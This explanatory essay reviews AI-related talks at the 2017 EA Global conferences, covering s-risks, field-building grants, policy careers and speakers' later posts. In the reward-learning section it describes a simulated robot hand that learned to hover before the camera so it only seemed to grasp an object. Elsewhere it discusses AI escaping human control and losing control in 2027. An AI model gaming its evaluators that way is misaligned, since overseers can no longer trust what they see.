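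Their estimates have since moved in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Someone who remembered only the year in the title could have thought the forecast was failing in February and coming true in November.

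The November post's title continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which is far more definite than a 35–65% chance. In the defence press, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, also reported experts' view that superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year. If 2027 passes uneventfully, the loss of credibility that Cotton-Barratt feared seems quite likely.

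But staying silent also has a downside, because Lifland and colleagues want companies and governments to pause or slow development before a superhuman AI researcher exists, and a warning after that would be useless. Cotton-Barratt's argument against false certainty still allows for publishing a probability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) applies much the same reasoning as that behind the 2017 portfolio. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and rejects both plans that need longer than that and plans with no fallback if 2027 passes without one.

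### Max Daniel's case for preventing suffering

Most work on existential risk aimed to prevent extinction. In Boston, two months before Cotton-Barratt divided effort by date, Max Daniel of the Foundational Research Institute said he wanted some of that work to go towards preventing futures worse than extinction.

Daniel called these s-risks, which he defines in *S-risks* as risks of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. He illustrated the idea with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a technician wants a digital copy of a woman's mind to run her owner's house. When the copy refuses, he speeds up her experience of time, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Suffering like hers would be an s-risk only if an enormous number of minds endured it.

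Daniel called it flawed to argue that s-risks should come first simply because they are the worst risks. He said the best use of effort also depends on how probable a risk is, how much it can be reduced and how many people are already working on it.

He expected many listeners to find the idea absurd. He replied that people judge probability partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they tend to underestimate the chance of events without precedent. An s-risk would require artificial minds that can suffer and superintelligent AI, which could spread such minds through space, and he thought both technologies plausible for other reasons. This made AI much more relevant to s-risks than asteroids or pandemics were. A shelter that saves humanity from extinction in a pandemic, for example, does little to change how the survivors' descendants treat other minds.

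Daniel also denied that this was Pascal's wager, in which the threat of hell outweighs any doubt about whether it exists. He said Pascal relied on one arbitrarily chosen religious tradition, whereas concern about s-risks draws on scientific theories and general knowledge of the world. The distinction is fair, but it helps his argument only if the evidence supports more than a tiny probability of s-risks.

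Daniel argued that suffering on such a scale could happen by accident, in answer to the objection that it would require evil intent. The first artificial minds might be unable to tell anyone that they were in pain. An AI with a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, might run simulations containing minds that suffer, in order to gather information. Rival agents might also threaten or inflict suffering to get their way, even if all of them disliked it. He pointed out that most of the people responsible for wars and factory farms do not want suffering for its own sake.

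Daniel responded to the possible objection that the subject was too strange to attract support. He said that ten years earlier almost everyone had ridiculed or dismissed concern about superintelligent AI, and that by 2017 Bill Gates was endorsing a book about it.

The weakest step in Daniel's argument is his claim that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, and that anyone who worries only about extinction bears the burden of proof. He argued that s-risks need no technology that people worried about AI did not already expect. That shows s-risks are possible, but it doesn't show that they are about as likely as extinction. AI could kill everyone without being able to suffer or creating anything that can, while an s-risk requires vast numbers of minds to suffer for a long time. He gave no estimates for any of these conditions.

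How much effort s-risks deserve also depends on values. People who give suffering special weight, as Daniel's institute did, have more reason to put s-risks first than people who think great happiness can outweigh great suffering. Daniel did not expect to persuade everyone, and hoped that some people would work on preventing extinction and others on s-risks.

Daniel's institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, has moved further towards AI. Its *Research* gives the center's goal as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI, and much of its work concerns conflict between AI systems, the last of Daniel's three routes. The center also takes cruelty more seriously than Daniel did in Boston. Its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* includes deliberate harm among the possible causes of s-risks and compares it with the cruelty of dictators.

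### What visitors noticed

Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, attended the San Francisco conference and wrote about it in *Fear And Loathing At Effective Altruism Global 2017* (2017), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He describes many research analysts who had directed hundreds of millions of dollars to good causes, and then stranger conversations in the common areas. People told him about the suffering of wild insects, redesigning the brain for permanent bliss, and whether fundamental particles might suffer.

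Alexander's account barely mentions AI. The clearest reference is in MacAskill's closing speech, where he urged the audience to "keep EA weird" and showed a slide with a picture of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence. Alexander concluded that the practical people and the strange ones were mostly the same people, and that they were unusually good.

At the same conference, the outside blogger who praised the AI speakers' qualifications mostly met people who were worried about machines with human-level intelligence. The following Tuesday, the blogger attended a US Chamber of Commerce panel on AI and government, which treated superintelligence, automation and biased algorithms as one vague worry. The speakers at EA Global had separated short-term from long-term problems, which the blogger found much more useful. Even so, the blogger preferred to work on AI that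 already existed, because human-level AI did not seem close.

These are two people's impressions, and each depends on which sessions that person attended. Together they suggest that people at the San Francisco conference could easily find discussion of AI or miss it.

That is a milder picture than the one Dylan Matthews gave in Vox after the 2015 EA Global. He complained that the conference "was dominated by talk of existential" risks and that a movement once mostly about global poverty was turning into one that funded computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Alexander answered in Slate Star Codex's *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015) that supporters of a popular view can mistake anything close to equal treatment for complete bias against them. Several effective altruists replied in *effective altruism is a big tent* that the movement should take the criticism seriously but had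 always been about challenging received wisdom.

Alexander's reply explains how Matthews could have been mistaken but doesn't establish whether he was. The figures Garfinkel gave in 2018 are more helpful. About 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants went to AI risk, and most effective altruists who answered surveys did not rank AI as the top priority. But AI was more prominent in the movement than its share of grants suggested. 80,000 Hours and CEA often presented AI careers as especially promising, and interest in AI had become part of the movement's culture. AI had not displaced poverty by 2018, though Matthews had noticed a real change of direction.

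### Ben Garfinkel's doubts

Garfinkel gave those figures in a talk at EA Global London in 2018, where he asked whether the arguments for working on AI were strong enough to support a much larger commitment. He agreed that AI would probably transform the world, but he didn't think this alone was a reason to work on it. He argued that an Englishman who foresaw the Industrial Revolution in 1780 could have done little to make it go well for people today.

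He then considered three more specific arguments. AI might cause wars between great powers, but few people had studied this, and even a fairly large war might have no effect lasting many generations. Early decisions about AI might become permanent, but history offers few examples of decisions that lasted for centuries and had predictable effects. Finally, an AI system might escape human control by accident, but most of the published arguments for this came from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and much of the writing predated modern machine learning.

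Garfinkel questioned the usual story, in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other, receives a simple goal and pursues it disastrously. He doubted that there would be a sudden jump. He also pointed out that developers usually train a system towards a goal while it becomes more capable, instead of adding the goal at the end. Machines can already learn things nobody can define precisely, such as how to recognise a face, and he questioned why human preferences should be so much harder.

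Despite these doubts, he ranked AI safety and governance well above most other causes because the field was so neglected. No cause offered a sure way to improve the distant future, and fewer than a hundred people were working in the field with that aim. He wanted people to examine the case more closely before the movement committed more to the field.

Commenters on the transcript disputed the comparison with 1780. One wrote that nobody feared the steam engine would kill everyone, and that safety research and policy might prevent AI from doing so. Another noted that there are many ways to build AI, so early choices could affect which kind prevails. These are good reasons to think people can have leverage over AI, but they don't show how much.

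Garfinkel's point about human preferences has held up fairly well. Four years later a commenter cited Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method in which a chatbot rewrites its answers to be more ethical and is then trained on the rewrites. In the 2026 discussion with Patel, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project considered how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice. The remaining worry is that a system may understand what people want without having the same goals.

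The evidence on sudden jumps is mixed. In 2018 Garfinkel recommended Christiano's writing to anyone who doubted such jumps, and Christiano now thinks superintelligence could come within a year. But progress can be fast without one system leaping ahead of all the others. Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind has recently caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in public models, which is hard to explain if a small lead quickly becomes unbeatable.

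His view that irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely any time soon, even with rapid progress, has held up less well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz considers it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027.

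Garfinkel also warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. He admitted that his own concern had shifted from accidents to war and instability. He had met safety researchers who no longer based their case on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. By November 2026 that idea was again central to the argument, now supported by METR's measurements.

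## What work and careers in AI safety and policy did speakers recommend?

Garfinkel ranked AI work highly because so few people were doing it. A year before Garfinkel's talk, Daniel Dewey had explained in San Francisco how Open Philanthropy was trying to bring more people into the field.

### Why Dewey wanted to build a field

Dewey put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%, based on conversations with many AI researchers. He named a year because Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate had referred to "the next 20 years", and he didn't want the date to move later each time someone repeated it. The figure now looks cautious, even compared with Ege Erdil's relatively late forecast.

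Dewey's "strategic risks" come from how governments and companies react to the prospect of such AI. They might race, start a pre-emptive conflict, or use a lead to take resources and rights from everyone else. His "misalignment risks", the subject of AI safety research, matter most once AI systems have great influence over the world. Like Dafoe, he thought racing would make these risks worse.

Dewey then compared two scenarios. In one, transformative AI arrives early and by surprise, when few people have spent their careers thinking about its long-term effects. In the other, professionals have worked on the subject for years and criticised one another's ideas. He thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second, so Open Philanthropy planned to make the fields of AI safety and AI strategy larger and better.

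This plan also gave Open Philanthropy something to measure. A funder can't run repeated experiments on the next century to find out which grants improve it, but it can track a field's growth and see which grants seem to help. Dewey admitted that growth might turn out to be the wrong goal. A field can double in size because researchers relabel their existing work, and quality, which he also wanted, is much harder to measure.

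In an earlier post on AI as an opportunity for philanthropists, Open Philanthropy had warned that publicity about AI risk could do harm by leading to inaccurate media coverage and then to premature regulation. It also argued in the post that philanthropy is especially good at giving new fields steady support over many years.

Dewey judged possible grants by whether they would be useful if human-level AI arrived within about 20 years, because Open Philanthropy thought it could make the most difference in that case. This reasoning is close to Cotton-Barratt's idea of leverage, but applied by one funder instead of a whole community.

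### Reward learning and reliability

The first of Dewey's two priorities for technical research was reward learning. Engineers can easily build a system that tries to increase a number, such as the balance of a bank account, but most of what people care about has no such number. Dewey wanted systems that work out people's goals by interacting with them, and that act cautiously when they are unsure and a mistake would be serious.

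He was most enthusiastic about a method that OpenAI and DeepMind had just published jointly in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Its six authors included Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, according to 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, scores each clip and uses the scores to predict the person's choice. For example, if clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. The researchers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices, and train the system to earn high scores.

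In one experiment, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, although a good backflip is hard to define in a formula. One weakness of the method is that it rewards whatever looks good to the person watching. OpenAI found that a simulated robot hand had learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

AI companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots, including ChatGPT, so Dewey was right that the research was promising. But the research also made AI products far more useful, which probably intensified the competition he worried about. Counting safety researchers or papers would not measure that side effect.

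Dewey's second priority was reliability. Developers train a system on a small fraction of the situations it will eventually face, and they need to know that it won't behave very differently in the rest. He showed a picture of a panda that someone had altered so that an image classifier mislabeled it, though it still looks like a panda to a person. Dewey called this a simple example and not a full picture of misalignment. Someone has to craft an image like that, but a rapidly changing world could put an AI system in unfamiliar situations without anyone intending it.

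jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, reports Amodei's view that the most valuable safety research also helps with present-day problems, and that researchers can work on it in the same way as on anything else in machine learning. The careers advice that went with his 80,000 Hours interview encouraged people with a quantitative background to try machine learning at home, and pointed out that the skills would lead to excellent jobs even if they decided against safety.

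### One field with people, another without

Dewey was much more confident about building the technical field than the strategic one. University machine learning departments already had people with the right skills, so money could help directly. But the parts of the field had to be developed together, because students need professors who will supervise them, professors need interested students, and both need workshops where they can agree on which questions matter.

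Dewey was especially keen on funding PhD students, even if AI could arrive soon, because they already have many of the skills and can start on the problems straight away. The researchers he had spoken to disagreed about how hard alignment would be, and their views covered much the same range as those listed in Dafoe's slides. Dewey argued that building a field and then finding the problems easy would be a pretty good outcome. The drawback would be that the same people and money could have gone to strategy or to another cause.

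Dewey said of AI strategy that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". A good AI strategist would need to know about geopolitics, global governance and the history of technology, and understand machine learning well enough to judge developers' forecasts. He knew of no academic discipline that trained such people. Open Philanthropy was funding FHI, talking to governments, companies and think tanks, and making a few experimental grants to see who would do productive work.

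The field grew anyway. The large number of applications for GovAI's fellowships shows that a shortage of interested people is no longer the main problem, but not how many applicants have the mix of skills Dewey described.

### What became of the grants

One of the largest academic grants Dewey mentioned went to Stuart Russell and other professors at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. It accounted for $5.5 million of the roughly $7.5 million that Open Philanthropy had given to work on AI risk by October 2016, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell later argued widely that AI systems should remain uncertain about what people want, which is close to Dewey's idea of reward learning.

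Another large grant went to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. Bengio later became one of the most prominent scientists warning about AI, and chaired the *International AI Safety Report*. He has said that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released more than five years after Dewey's talk, changed his mind. The grant may have made him more receptive, or it may have had little to do with his change of view.

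The partnership with OpenAI was more unusual. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Dewey described it as an active partnership and said he had high hopes for it. He also welcomed OpenAI's safety research with DeepMind, a potential rival. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, added a for-profit arm in 2019 and is now one of the main competitors in the kind of race that Dewey wanted to prevent. The board seat gave Open Philanthropy some influence for a few years, but not enough to keep OpenAI out of that race.

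An audience member asked whether the grant was a bet on openness. Dewey said it wasn't, because OpenAI treated openness as a good place to start and would not release something if it expected terrible consequences. He said the fear that a small group will gain too much power is a reason to favour openness, while the fear that a single hostile actor could do immense harm is a reason to favour secrecy. He wanted experts to study particular scenarios in detail instead of choosing a side. His reading of OpenAI proved correct in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version for fear of misuse. It released that version nine months later.

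Open Philanthropy was also still in talks with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that does more mathematical and theoretical work on AI safety. It had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records a renewal of $3.75 million over three years. Dewey's planned fellowship for PhD students went ahead, and Open Philanthropy named its first seven AI Fellows in 2018.

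### Jason Matheny's case for government

Jason Matheny instead proposed solving the problem of finding the right people by sending more effective altruists into government. In 2017 he was director of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services. He spoke in Boston without slides because, he said, they are much harder to get through government review.

Matheny (2017) planned to be an architect until he came across a World Bank report on how cheaply health programmes can save lives. He then spent several years working on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. When scientists built a virus from scratch for the first time in 2002, he began to worry that someone would recreate smallpox or the 1918 influenza. He started working on engineered threats, which led him to FHI, but he thought people like Nick Bostrom were better at the research. He joined government to get more money to people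 he considered smarter than himself.

His best example was the programme manager, a post that IARPA and similar agencies often give to scientists in their thirties for no more than five years. Each manager gets tens of millions of dollars and a lot of freedom to solve a technical problem. One biologist at IARPA had over $50 million to find better ways to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences, more than six times what Open Philanthropy had given to all work on AI risk by October 2016. The agency expected him to spend a quarter of his budget on testing whether the research was working.

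Matheny said that fairly junior staff at the White House budget office and on congressional committees can also affect enormous sums. He calculated that a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision is worth a billion dollars in expectation. This is too generous, because it assumes the $10 billion would otherwise achieve nothing. If affecting the decision made the money 5% more useful, a 10% chance of doing so would be worth $50 million. That is still a lot for one junior official, provided the official has better judgment than whoever would otherwise have had the job.

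AI was only part of Matheny's talk. His agency, IARPA, had jointly led the White House's strategy for AI research and development, and he had worried about AI accidents and autonomous weapons. But he recommended government posts just as strongly to people who cared about vaccines or farm animals. He advised the audience to find officials whose jobs they would like and read their biographies to see how they got there, to study the intersection of policy and technology, and to keep moving between government, universities and industry. IARPA needed philosophers as well as computer scientists, and most of the people who worked there were contractors.

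### Wait for a strategy, or propose one?

Matheny said there were already too few effective altruists to fill the useful jobs in government. Carrick Flynn, who managed FHI's AI strategy programme and did most of its recruiting, thought most people interested in AI policy would have to wait. Flynn (2017) published *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that September, about six weeks after the San Francisco conference.

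Flynn believed that the field was stuck because nobody had clarified its basic questions, such as how to prevent an arms race, how open AI research should be, and whether one developer or several would end up in control. He called this work "disentanglement research" and gave Bostrom as the best example of someone who could do it. Once researchers had broken the questions into smaller ones, specialists could study them, and governments could act on the results.

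Until then, he thought, it was unwise to push for most concrete policies. He didn't know whether governments should set up a national AI laboratory or make developers strictly liable for accidents. Laws are hard to reverse, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. He recommended that people build their skills, get into positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, and be ready to act quickly once there was a clear direction.

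Flynn had tried disentanglement research himself and thought he had failed. He couldn't say what made people good at it, and the only reliable sign he knew of was having done it before. A commenter on *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* replied that disentanglement research itself needed disentangling. Another reader, in *AI policy is important, but we don't really know where to begin*, broadly agreed with Flynn but found the term unclear and wanted a simple example. A later piece of careers advice, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, repeats that the field needs this kind of research because its key questions are not yet formalised.

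Flynn named two kinds of people who could help immediately. Experts on China, international relations, law or forecasting could contribute to research, and good managers and administrators could keep the organisations running. FHI alone had four such operations jobs to fill. Tanya Singh, who had commented on a draft of the post, spoke on the importance of operations roles at the London conference five weeks later, according to the EA Forum.

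Miles Brundage, a research fellow at FHI, had written a careers guide for 80,000 Hours, which published an interview with him two days after the Boston conference ended. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin (2017) asked him which questions mattered most. Brundage chose how to get developers to use safety methods when a competitor might gain by skipping them. He suggested that developers could agree to share their latest breakthroughs or computing power only with those who accepted safety monitoring, which would give anyone who wanted to stay at the cutting edge a reason to take part. He said the idea was not fully worked out.

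Brundage thought AI policy was where AI safety had been a few years earlier, when people could describe the problem but had no research agenda. He agreed with Flynn that governments should not rush into leading AI development, because that might encourage a race, but he thought some first steps were safe, such as hiring officials who understand AI. He also thought a few leading developers might be able to slow down together in the last stages of development to check each other's safety procedures. Dafoe and Dewey were more doubtful about slowing AI, though they were talking about slowing the whole field.

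Brundage's approach looks better in hindsight. If early laws are hard to reverse, as Flynn said, people who wait for a complete strategy leave others to write them. Working on a specific proposal can also help people find out which basic questions matter. Flynn's post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", and 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which Brundage put together, has a warning that it is probably outdated. Flynn's advice to seek influence did not depend on waiting, and he followed it in 2022, when he ran unsuccessfully for the US Congress.

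### Helen Toner's talk and the two panels

In November, Open Philanthropy seemed to see the two fields much as Dewey had in August. The short description of the London talk by Toner, Dewey's colleague at Open Philanthropy, refers to building the field of technical safety research but only to supporting "initial work" on strategy and policy. She also told attendees how they could get involved, but the description doesn't include her suggestions.

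Toner had also been on both San Francisco panels. She joined Leike of DeepMind, Brundage, and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, on "Working in AI". One listing also includes Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI, but the EA Forum's does not. The panelists came from a company, a university institute, a nonprofit and a funder, which were most of the kinds of places where someone could do this work in 2017. Toner and Leike also sat on "Musings on AI", with Amodei, Tasha McCauley and others.

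Much of the career advice in San Francisco was not about AI. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes a room where 80,000 Hours coached a steady stream of students all day. He jokes that they learned management consulting is good preparation for running a charity.

### Where the speakers went

Several of these speakers later held some of the most influential posts in AI.

| Speaker | Post in 2017 | Later posts |
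|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Research scientist, OpenAI | Vice-president of research, OpenAI; co-founder and chief executive, Anthropic |
| Jan Leike | Research scientist, DeepMind | Co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team (2023–2024); Anthropic (from 2024) |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University (from 2019); OpenAI board (2021–2023) |
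| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | OpenAI board (2018–2023) |
| Miles Brundage | Research fellow, FHI | Policy research, OpenAI (2018–2024) |
| Malo Bourgon | Chief operating officer, MIRI | Chief executive, MIRI (from 2023) |
| Jason Matheny | Director, IARPA | Founding director, CSET (2019); president of the research organisation RAND (from 2022) |

Amodei helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 before leaving OpenAI, according to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). In January 2026, when he was still Anthropic's chief executive, he repeated his prediction that AI could match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). Brundage had told Wiblin that working inside a company gives policy researchers a better view of what is actually happening, and he soon joined OpenAI himself.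 On the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, he and two colleagues recorded 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*.

Some of them found that a senior post did not guarantee control. Toner and McCauley were among the OpenAI directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days and both women left the board. Leike resigned from the company the following May, saying it had put products ahead of safety.

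The speakers were already working in the field before they spoke at EA Global, which is most likely why they were invited. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that he became interested in the safety of advanced AI around 2012, while reading online as a master's student. Amodei was advising Open Philanthropy by October 2013, when he went with Karnofsky to question MIRI's leaders about their plans. Karnofsky opened that meeting by admitting that he and his advisers often thought MIRI's strategy was bad, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

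Amodei and Leike had also met before the San Francisco conference. They shared a panel at a conference on beneficial AI in January 2017 (Future of Life Institute, 2017), and their joint paper on human preferences came out in June. According to *Government-driven science and technology* (Matheny, 2016), Matheny had worked at FHI and was already director of IARPA when he spoke at EA Global in 2016.

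The link between the conferences and their speakers' later careers looks stronger in hindsight than it is. People remember "Musings on AI" because of what four of its members did later, and pay less attention to sessions whose speakers stayed out of the news. A conference that invites many of the people in a small field will include some of its future leaders even if it has no effect on them.

Wiblin told Brundage that much of the latest thinking on AI strategy was not yet public, and Brundage agreed that some of it existed only in internal documents. He advised newcomers to read what they could and then contact people in the field, who could point them to the rest. In 2017, an EA Global conference was one of the easiest places to meet those people.
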